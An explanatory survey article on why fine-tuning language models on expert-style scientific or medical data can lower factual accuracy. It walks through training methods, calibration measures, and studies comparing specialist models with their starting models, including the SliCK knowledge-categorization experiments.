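# How fine-tuning a language model to sound like an expert can make it less factually reliable

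## What it means to train a model to sound like an expert

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies and research groups often fine-tune a general model, or train it further, on clinical dialogues, legal opinions or scientific papers so that it uses the field's vocabulary and answers the way a practitioner would. The general model is called the starting model, and the fine-tuned model is called the specialist model.

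Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* that scientific models were, on the whole, less factually reliable than the models they were built from, although most people who commission a specialist model expect it to know its field better. It is harder to say whether the expert manner itself contributes to such a loss. The answer depends on how the training works and on what "accurate" and "confident" mean when they describe a program.

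### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on later training stages, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, but only the one with further training answered like an assistant. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only pretraining, continued past the name into governors, dates and stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the terms of office in two sentences and stopped.

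Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that manner. Developers collect prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce each answer token by token. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this loss:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes the model hardest where the example differs most from what it would have written. Lambert explains that this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum and take much smaller steps. The loss doesn't measure whether the example is true. It can be used to teach drug doses or bedside manner. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used it to train a Llama 3 model to soothe patients.

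*Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (2025) describes a typical medical training run. The training set contained 92,000 examples of doctors' tasks, 51,000 medical exam questions and 101,000 general instructions, which the researchers added to preserve general ability. The models went through the full set three times. Some developers first use continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict raw text from the field. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system trained this way on 3.5 million patient records.

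Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, where A and B are two thin, trainable matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported that the method could cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

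Preference tuning usually follows SFT. People, or a model used in their place, compare two answers and pick the better one, so the model being trained has no single answer to copy. The accuracy of an answer matters only to the extent that these judges notice it. In the classic version, developers fit a reward model that scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a judge will choose. An answer that scores one point higher is predicted to be chosen about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization, a shorter method, uses the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

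### Style and facts in one training answer

Expert-style training data teaches a model at least three things besides facts: specialist vocabulary, a persona and a reasoning template. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) notes that specialist vocabulary includes both coined terms, such as "hydromyelia", and ordinary words with a technical sense, such as "tears" for ruptures in muscle. A persona is a consistent character, such as a senior physician. A user can ask for one in the prompt, but fine-tuning builds it into the weights, so it appears unasked. A reasoning template is a fixed form of step-by-step argument that comes before the conclusion. For the medical dialogue model *Doctor-R1* (2025), a different language model wrote such reasoning into part of the training data, so Doctor-R1 learned to copy another model's version of how a doctor thinks.

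An invented example from a diabetes clinic shows how tightly these are bound up with the facts. A patient asks whether taking metformin, a common diabetes drug, calls for blood tests. In the training answer below, italics mark style and bold marks facts. (The eGFR is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood.)

> *As a physician who manages diabetes every day, I would approach this systematically. First, renal function:* metformin is ***contraindicated*** **at an eGFR below 30**, and **the label calls for a test at least once a year**. *Second, haematological and neurological sequelae:* **long-term use can lower vitamin B12**, and **B12 deficiency can damage nerves**. *I therefore recommend periodic surveillance of both.*

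A plain version of the metformin answer keeps all four facts: patients with an eGFR under 30 should not take the drug, those who take it need a kidney test every year, it can lower B12 over time, and low B12 can harm the nerves. Changing 30 to 45 in the original answer would make it wrong, but it would sound just as expert. The word "contraindicated" is part of both the style and the facts, because it is a professional's word and also carries the warning. A model that handled such words badly would lose some accuracy along with its polish, so the distinction between style and fact is useful but imperfect.

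In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned chat model write answers, then checked how the untuned model ranked each token given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples, the token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The large shifts were mostly in words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", while most of the words that answered the question changed little.

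There are reasons to doubt that specialist fine-tuning works the same way, changing the voice and leaving the facts alone. The models tested were general assistants, and the untuned model was continuing text that the tuned one had begun, which may have steered it to the same answer. Lambert also rejects the wider claim that later training is superficial, pointing out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a pretrained model's scores across many reasoning tests. And the loss treats "30" in the clinic answer the same way as "systematically", so training on that answer pushes the model towards both. There is less dispute that SFT picks up surface style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied a similar token test to models trained for reasoning and found that SFT absorbed the phrasing of its training corpus, while a reinforcement-learning method changed the original model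 much less.

### Accuracy and hallucination

Factual accuracy here mostly means accuracy in closed-book answering, where the model gets the question but no search engine or supporting documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses this setting to measure what is stored in the weights, as does *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), with 1,000 short questions whose answers are easy to check. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so damage to stored knowledge should be easiest to see in closed-book tests, though a specialist model with a good search tool may do better in use than its closed-book score suggests.

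This literature uses "hallucination" in two senses, the broader of which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also showed that pretraining alone produces such errors, so errors found after fine-tuning can't all be attributed to the fine-tuning. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

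In the narrow sense, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way to isolate what fine-tuning destroys. The narrow and broad counts can differ a good deal. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before fine-tuning, and afterwards gets ten of those wrong but ten others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but it has ten hallucinations in the narrow sense and, if it never declines to answer, 30 in the broad sense.

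Unlike the answer to a short question, a paragraph can be partly right, so researchers break it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and report the share that evidence supports. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method and used it to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. If a specialist model repeats the clinic answer with 45 in place of 30, three of the answer's four claims are correct, so the answer scores 75%.

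That score measures the share of claims that a chosen source supports, and the source may be incomplete. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version, explains that every claim has equal weight. The wrong kidney threshold therefore lowers the score by 0.25, the same as an error about the yearly test, although the threshold error could change who gets the drug.

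### Calibration and the three kinds of confidence

A model can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if its confidence tells users when to check. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

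ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, a model gives 60 with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right (70%), a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A model can have a calibration error of zero, the best possible score, and still give confidence levels that don help anyone pick out its mistakes. The model in this example is right 66 times in 100, so it would reach zero by attaching 66% confidence to every answer. For this reason, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also measure discrimination, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. They found that instruction tuning generally improved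 discrimination in the models' internal signals but made calibration worse. Many starting models have already been instruction-tuned, so a specialist model's calibration means little unless it is compared with its own starting model's.

All this requires a measure of confidence, and there is more than one. Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words it produces. Stated confidence is how certain the wording sounds. Perceived expertise is how competent the reader thinks the source is. In the clinic answer, the model might have given "30" a probability of 0.4, with 45 and 60 close behind, and still have written without hedging that the drug is contraindicated below 30. The patient would see an orderly argument in a physician's voice, but not the 0.4 or the alternatives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that calibration is a property of the internal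 probabilities and is not automatically visible to the user.

A model's stated confidence is only weakly linked to its internal confidence, even before anyone trains it to sound like an expert. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to the options they chose. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These ratings don't measure tone, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured with a tool that scores the certainty of each sentence from its wording.

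Internal confidence is harder to measure for a whole paragraph than for a multiple-choice question, where it is simply the probability of the chosen letter. Terranova and colleagues warn that a paragraph's average token probability partly reflects how fluent the text is, and in their test with open questions it was less well calibrated than the models' hedged wording. Readers' judgments of a model's confidence are also imprecise. When the same researchers asked people how sure an AI seemed to be, the English-speaking annotators' ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide.

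Fine-tuning a model to sound like an expert may make it seem more confident and knowledgeable while making it less accurate. The expert style might itself reduce accuracy, or the facts in the training answers might reduce it while the style hides the loss. Preference tuning could also contribute if judges reward answers that sound like a physician's without checking the facts. Comparing a specialist model with its starting model cannot separate the effects of style and facts, because each training answer contains both. Researchers can partly separate them by fine-tuning a second copy of the starting model on the same conversations, rewritten in a neutral tone. If both copies lose the same amount of accuracy, the expert style did not cause the loss.

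## Specialist models compared with the models they were made from

To find out whether specialist models lose accuracy, researchers have to test each one against the model it was made from, but some of the most striking figures come from studies that compare unrelated models. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. In one task, the model has to answer a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and in another it has to provide the web link for a paper given its title. The median general model answered without hallucinating 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points.

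This gap doesn't show that medical training made the models less accurate. The study compared general models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.6%, with medical models such as MedGemma, which Google built from its much smaller Gemma models and which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. An early version of the study compared MedAlpaca-13B, a medical model built from Meta's LLaMA models, with OpenAI's o1-preview. Models this far apart differ in size, age, pretraining data and training in reasoning, and any of these differences could produce a 25-point gap. If an old 13-billion-parameter model scored 45% and its medical version scored 51%, medical training would have added six points, but the medical version would still be 25 points behind a modern general model that scored 76%.

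By these figures, a hospital choosing among the available models would still have done better with a large general one. The study attributes the general models' advantage to broad pretraining and reasoning ability. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge, so a medical model could do badly on such tasks without having lost any facts. In *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that read medical images as well as text, the medical models hallucinated more than the general ones even though they did better on standard medical tasks.

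### Seven scientific models and their starting models

Abu Ahmad and colleagues paired each specialist with its starting model. They collected 2,500 scientific concepts, 500 from each of five areas: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and the humanities concepts came from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. Each of 18 models wrote a roughly 200-word paragraph on every concept without source documents, then listed references for it. Seven of the models were scientific specialists, nine were open general models, and two were commercial systems included as reference points, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar.

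The researchers split each paragraph into atomic claims and measured the share that the source article supported, with a penalty for very short answers. For eight of the models they also checked the claims against Google search results. They rated stated confidence from the wording, on a scale of 1 to 6, and took internal confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens. For the references, they looked up each title in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. If a model lists n references and v of them exist, its score is

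score = 2PR / (P + R), where P = v / n and R = min(v / 5, 1)

The 5 is the median number of references across all models and prompts. A model that lists five references, one of them real, scores 0.20. If it lists ten, two of them real, it scores 0.27, although the share of real references is the same.

As a group, the specialists did worse on every measure of accuracy. The median share of supported claims was 0.667 for the general models and 0.632 for the specialists. The web-search check gave 0.647 and 0.600, and the median citation score fell from 0.182 to zero. The specialists' wording was slightly more assertive (4.869 against 4.837), but their internal confidence was lower, with a typical token having a probability of about 86%, compared with 88% in the general models. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning makes models sound more certain while lowering their internal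 confidence.

These differences are small, although all of them are statistically significant with 2,500 answers per model. The gap is 0.15 standard deviations for supported claims, 0.13 for the web-search check, 0.15 for stated confidence, 0.22 for citations and 0.36 for internal confidence. A gap of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen answer from a general model scores better than one from a specialist about 54 times in 100. The general group also includes two Llama 2 chat models that have no specialist partner in the paired tests.

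The results for the pairs themselves are more varied. Each cell in the table below gives the starting model's figure, then the specialist's. The figures are medians, except for the citation scores, which are means because several of the medians are zero. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

| Specialist (starting model) | Supported claims | Stated confidence | Internal confidence per token | Citation score |
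|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.683 → 0.650 | 4.821 → 4.820* | 70% → 69% | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.690 → 0.615 | 4.860 → 4.845 | 89% → 91% | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.684 → 0.600 | 4.845 → 4.806 | 89% → 85% | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| S1-Base-32B (Qwen3 32B) | 0.680 → 0.625 | 4.877 → 4.898 | 86% → 90% | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| S1-Base-8B (Qwen3 8B) | 0.706 → 0.630 | 4.892 → 4.940 | 91% → 87% | 0.27 → 0.16 |
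| SciTulu-70B (Tulu 2 70B) | 0.682 → 0.684* | 4.826 → 4.839 | 82% → 85% | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| SciTulu-7B (Tulu 2 7B) | 0.647 → 0.651* | 4.812 → 4.854 | 85% → 80% | 0.06 → 0.01 |

OpenScholar-8B scored slightly lower than its base model on the check against source articles but higher on the web-search check, at 0.651 compared with 0.619. Its developers designed it to answer using retrieved papers, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues think explains the gain, although their prompts supplied no papers.

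SciLitLLM1.5-14B contradicts the main result on both kinds of confidence. Its claims were less well supported than its starting model's, but its wording was slightly more cautious and its internal confidence was higher. SciLitLLM1.5-7B did worse on both accuracy checks, and both kinds of confidence also fell, so its tone at least changed in the right direction. The penalty for short answers may explain some of the drop in accuracy for these two models, whose paragraphs averaged about 115 words, compared with 136 to 151 for their starting models.

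S1-Base-32B's share of supported claims dropped, while its internal confidence and the assertiveness of its wording both rose. S1-Base-8B fits the headline finding best, with a large fall in supported claims, lower internal confidence and the biggest rise in assertive wording of any pair. SciTulu-70B lost no measurable accuracy on the source-article check and almost none on the web-search check, and both kinds of confidence rose. SciTulu-7B also kept its accuracy, but its wording grew more assertive as its internal confidence fell.

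Supported claims fell clearly in five of the seven pairs. Only S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B clearly showed both lower internal confidence and higher stated confidence, and of the two, only S1-Base-8B also became less accurate. OpenScholar's internal confidence also fell, but the rise in its average stated confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. Internal confidence seems to depend on model size, since it fell in all four specialists with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger ones.

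The changes in tone are also so small that few readers would notice them. Even S1-Base-8B moved by only 0.05 on the 1-to-6 scale. Across the six models with complete results, stated confidence had almost no correlation with any other measure, so an assertive paragraph was about as likely to be well supported as a cautious one.

The most consistent result is that citation scores fell in all seven pairs. But every specialist also listed fewer references than its starting model, and the formula gives longer lists higher scores. Qwen3 8B averaged 12.5 references per paragraph, and S1-Base-8B averaged 5.9. If one reference in five were real in both cases, the scores would be about 0.29 and 0.22, so shorter lists could explain much of the measured fall from 0.27 to 0.16. SciTulu-7B averaged only 0.2 references, partly because it tended to repeat the two examples in the prompt, which the researchers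 didn't count. S1-Base-32B gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, against three for its starting model, though a reader might prefer no reference to an invented one.

The study did not control for large differences in how the seven specialists were trained. The four SciLitLLM and S1-Base models had continued pretraining on scientific text (170 million documents for S1-Base), and their supported claims fell by 0.24 to 0.30 standard deviations. For the three OpenScholar and SciTulu models, whose developers disclose only supervised fine-tuning, the change was 0.09 or less. SciTulu's training data also included the general instructions used for the Tulu family. Heavy training on papers or the family of the starting model could equally explain the difference, because all four models with continued pretraining came from Qwen models and the other three from the Llama line. Abu Ahmad and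 colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined outcome of current practice rather than the effect of any single cause, and that human judges agreed only modestly with their automatic checks.

### Medical models under their own best prompts

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with their starting models on questions with fixed answers. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and half of the medical models had trained on research articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Some questions tested the kind of medical knowledge found in licensing exams, and others were about a patient's clinical notes, which were included in the prompt.

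The layout of a prompt can change a model's score considerably, so the researchers looked for the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included three worked examples, they tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of examples and kept the combination that scored highest on a separate set of questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference between the two models' scores, and counted a win or a loss only if that interval excluded zero. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the medical model won or lost.

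| Test | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after further fine-tuning of both models | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after further fine-tuning of both models | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

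Without further fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won on every test. Not all of these losses reflect missing knowledge. The researchers marked an answer wrong unless it matched exactly one of the options, and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for example, often responded to questions about clinical notes by refusing or writing irrelevant text. When the researchers restricted the models to answer letters, losses on medical knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Some of the medical models had apparently become worse at following a question's format, which is also a defect.

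Jeong and colleagues also explain why so many developers have reported gains. When they tuned the prompt for the medical model alone, gave the same prompt to the starting model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical models' win rate on medical knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For one model, Clinical-Camel-70B, the choice of prompt alone reversed the result. With three examples and a separately tuned prompt for each model, it won no comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. When both models used a prompt tuned only for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one set of questions, the best prompt layouts for the two models differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". None of the original papers on the ten medical models tested whether its gains were statistically significant.

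A few models did improve. BioMistral-7B beat its starting model in 30.8% of the knowledge comparisons without examples in the prompt and 46.2% of those with three, and never lost one, though its scores were still low. Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B gained around 20 percentage points on some tests with full-length clinical notes. Their starting model, Llama 2 70B, had no instruction tuning, so part of this gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all. On a smaller set of tests with shorter notes and examples in the prompt, Med42 kept its advantage but Clinical-Camel did not.

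The strongest result in favour of medical training comes from the last stage of the study, when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on questions like those in the test. The medical models then never lost a comparison on medical knowledge, and their average gain was 1.6 percentage points. Further training could evidently build on their earlier medical training. The small gain is less surprising if, as Jeong and colleagues suggest, the general models' pretraining data already included much of the same medical text.

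These results are compatible with the losses in the scientific models. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model invents references or makes unsupported claims when it writes, so a specialist model could do as well on exam questions as the model it was made from and still write less reliable explanations.

### Gains outside closed-book recall

Fine-tuning may help more in fields with little public text. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) cites ChipNeMo, a set of chip-design models from 2023 that beat the Llama 2 models they were made from by about 20% in accuracy on chip-design tasks. A general model has probably seen far less about a chip company's internal tools than about common diseases, so it has more to learn.

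In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 26,104 hospital discharge summaries. They also describe their model, which summarizes patients' records, as less prone to hallucination after fine-tuning. However, their headline figures don't compare hallucination rates before and after fine-tuning. Most of the figures concern a separate rule-based program that checks each statement in a summary against the patient's record. It reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries. The other figures measure how closely the summaries resemble reference texts.

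Zeba and colleagues also describe more direct evidence from earlier work by Hegselmann and colleagues, who substantially reduced Llama 2's factual errors by fine-tuning it on discharge summaries free of unsupported statements. These summaries had the form and vocabulary of clinical writing, so a professional style is at least compatible with better accuracy when the training examples contain only what the patient's record supports.

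Summarizing is an easier test of factual reliability than answering from memory, because the facts are in the prompt. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) asked people with a medical background to rate text from six general models for factual correctness on a scale of 1 to 100. Summaries of research articles averaged 84, and answers from memory averaged 63. The ratings cover only 20 texts for each task, but the gap is wide. A model could become more faithful when summarizing patient charts while recalling medical facts less accurately, and a test on summaries would not reveal the decline.

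Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library so new that it probably wasn't in the model's original training data. They didn't test the starting model, so their results show what the model picked up but not whether anything got worse. Its answers to test questions averaged 86 words and 2.4 specialist terms, compared with 48 words and 1.6 terms in the reference answers. The model used more terms because its answers were longer, and it used slightly fewer per 100 words than the reference answers did. GPT-4 judged about 82% of the answers correct, although nearly half of those contained details that weren't in the reference answer.

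However, the test questions closely resembled the training questions. To find out whether the model had learned the library itself, the researchers chose 39 new names of functions and parameters and gave the model up to four tests on each, dropping a name once the model failed. The model had to describe what the name referred to, then supply the name for a given task, then pick it out from similar names, and finally relate it to an equivalent in another company's software. It described 20 of the 23 names whose purpose is easy to guess, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the other 16. It passed the second test for nine names, the third for one and the fourth for none.

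The model's mistakes still sounded like product documentation. One question was whether Lamini could work with audio and video. The model's answer was that Lamini could do so effectively, and that users could train Lamini's engine on all these types of data. The reference answer was that Lamini was not designed to process video directly and might need additional tools.

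## Training on answers that contain facts the model does not know

The Lamini model described video features in the style of product documentation, although nothing suggests it had learned whether the library could handle video. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman offered an explanation for answers like this in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Researchers call his explanation the behaviour-cloning account, because behaviour cloning means training a model to copy example answers.

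According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a way to use that graph. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, answered "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to answer from the graph. Another question might be about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the title isn't in the graph, the model learns to supply a title anyway. Both training answers are correct, so checking the data for errors wouldn't prevent the problem, and the people who write the answers usually can't tell which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger model's answers.

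Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. People who already know something have no reason to ask about it or look it up. A model that copies them doesn't ask either, even when it lacks the information, so it guesses and continues as if the guess were correct. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output marks the guess.

### One training answer, step by step

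The metformin answer from the diabetes clinic shows how the loss could produce this habit. Suppose the starting model has learned that metformin is risky for people with weak kidneys, but not the exact limit. After the words "metformin is contraindicated", it gives a probability of 0.6 to a vague ending such as "in severe kidney disease" and 0.1 to each of four exact limits: an eGFR below 15, 30, 45 or 60. (These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, each ending counts as one token.) The physician wrote 30, so this part of the answer adds −log 0.1, or 2.30, to the loss.

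Training can bring that loss close to zero by linking metformin to 30. It can also reduce the loss by shifting probability from vague endings to exact ones without favouring any exact ending. If the probability of the vague ending drops to zero and that of each of the four limits rises to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. The model then always states a limit, but the correct one is no more likely than the others, so it is wrong three times out of four.

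A real training step probably strengthens both the link between metformin and 30 and the habit of giving a figure. But the link helps only with answers about metformin, while the habit lowers the loss on every answer in which a physician gives a figure. If a user later asks about a drug whose limit the model never learned, the model gives a precise limit in a physician's voice, because none of its thousands of training answers showed a physician who lacked the fact.

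### How researchers classify facts as known or unknown

Testing this account requires a way to tell which training facts are new to a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced one, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it sometimes picks a less probable one. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

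| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The shares come from testing Google's PaLM 2-S model on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the Wikidata database. When the researchers asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, so the fact counts as MaybeKnown. It placed a town called Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas but never in Hubbard County, the correct answer, so that fact counts as Unknown.

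The Unknown category seems reliable, since even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The boundaries between the other categories are less reliable. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) classified a set of facts twice using the same Qwen2-7B model, with no training in between. About 9% of the HighlyKnown facts and 22% of the MaybeKnown ones changed category.

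### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and answers that differed only in their share of Unknown facts. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born or where a company was founded. The test shared no people, places or other items with the training questions and answers, so the models had to answer from what they knew before fine-tuning. If one model scored lower than another, it had become worse at using that knowledge. The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data, and tested it after each one.

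The models learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made little difference to accuracy. By 50 epochs the models could reproduce every training answer, and the more Unknown facts a set contained, the more accuracy its model had lost. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

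The researchers summarized these results with a linear equation. If N is the size of the training set, and K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, then

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N

Learning Unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set is associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy, while learning the same number of known facts is associated with a gain of about 0.7. The equation behind these estimates accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven relations that were absent from the training data, though the loss was smaller, at about 0.3 points for a tenth of the training set (a coefficient of −3.0). So training a model on the locations of unfamiliar towns could make it worse at recalling who wrote a book.

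The number of epochs is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning is safe, because the size of each training step matters too. The medical training run described earlier is therefore not necessarily safe just because it went through its data only three times. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with a learning rate five times as high and smaller batches. In their main model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they trained only on known facts.

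Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. The last column of the table below gives accuracy on test questions whose answers were HighlyKnown before fine-tuning.

| Training facts | Test accuracy at best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
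| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

A model trained for 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone got more than four in ten of the easiest questions wrong. More surprisingly, MaybeKnown facts made better training data than HighlyKnown ones. At the best stopping point, the models trained on each type both answered over 98% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, but the one trained on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9% of the MaybeKnown questions right, compared with 60.1% for the one trained on HighlyKnown facts. Training a model on facts it recalls unreliably seems to help it recall similar facts.

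Training on partly known facts can also weaken a model's grasp of facts it knew well. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts, about 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts moved up at least one category, although none of them were in the training data. But 21% of the HighlyKnown facts moved down, more than twice the share that changed when the researchers simply repeated the classification. In Llama 3 8B, 14% of the HighlyKnown facts moved down.

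### What a model says when it does not know

The behaviour-cloning account also predicts how a model will respond to questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, reasoned that a model has no useful way to tell one unfamiliar training question from another. It can still reduce its loss by making the same "blind guess" for all of them, giving each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs among the unfamiliar training examples. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would make the same blind guess whenever a user asked it something unfamiliar.

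In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models tended towards the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the second moved towards B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

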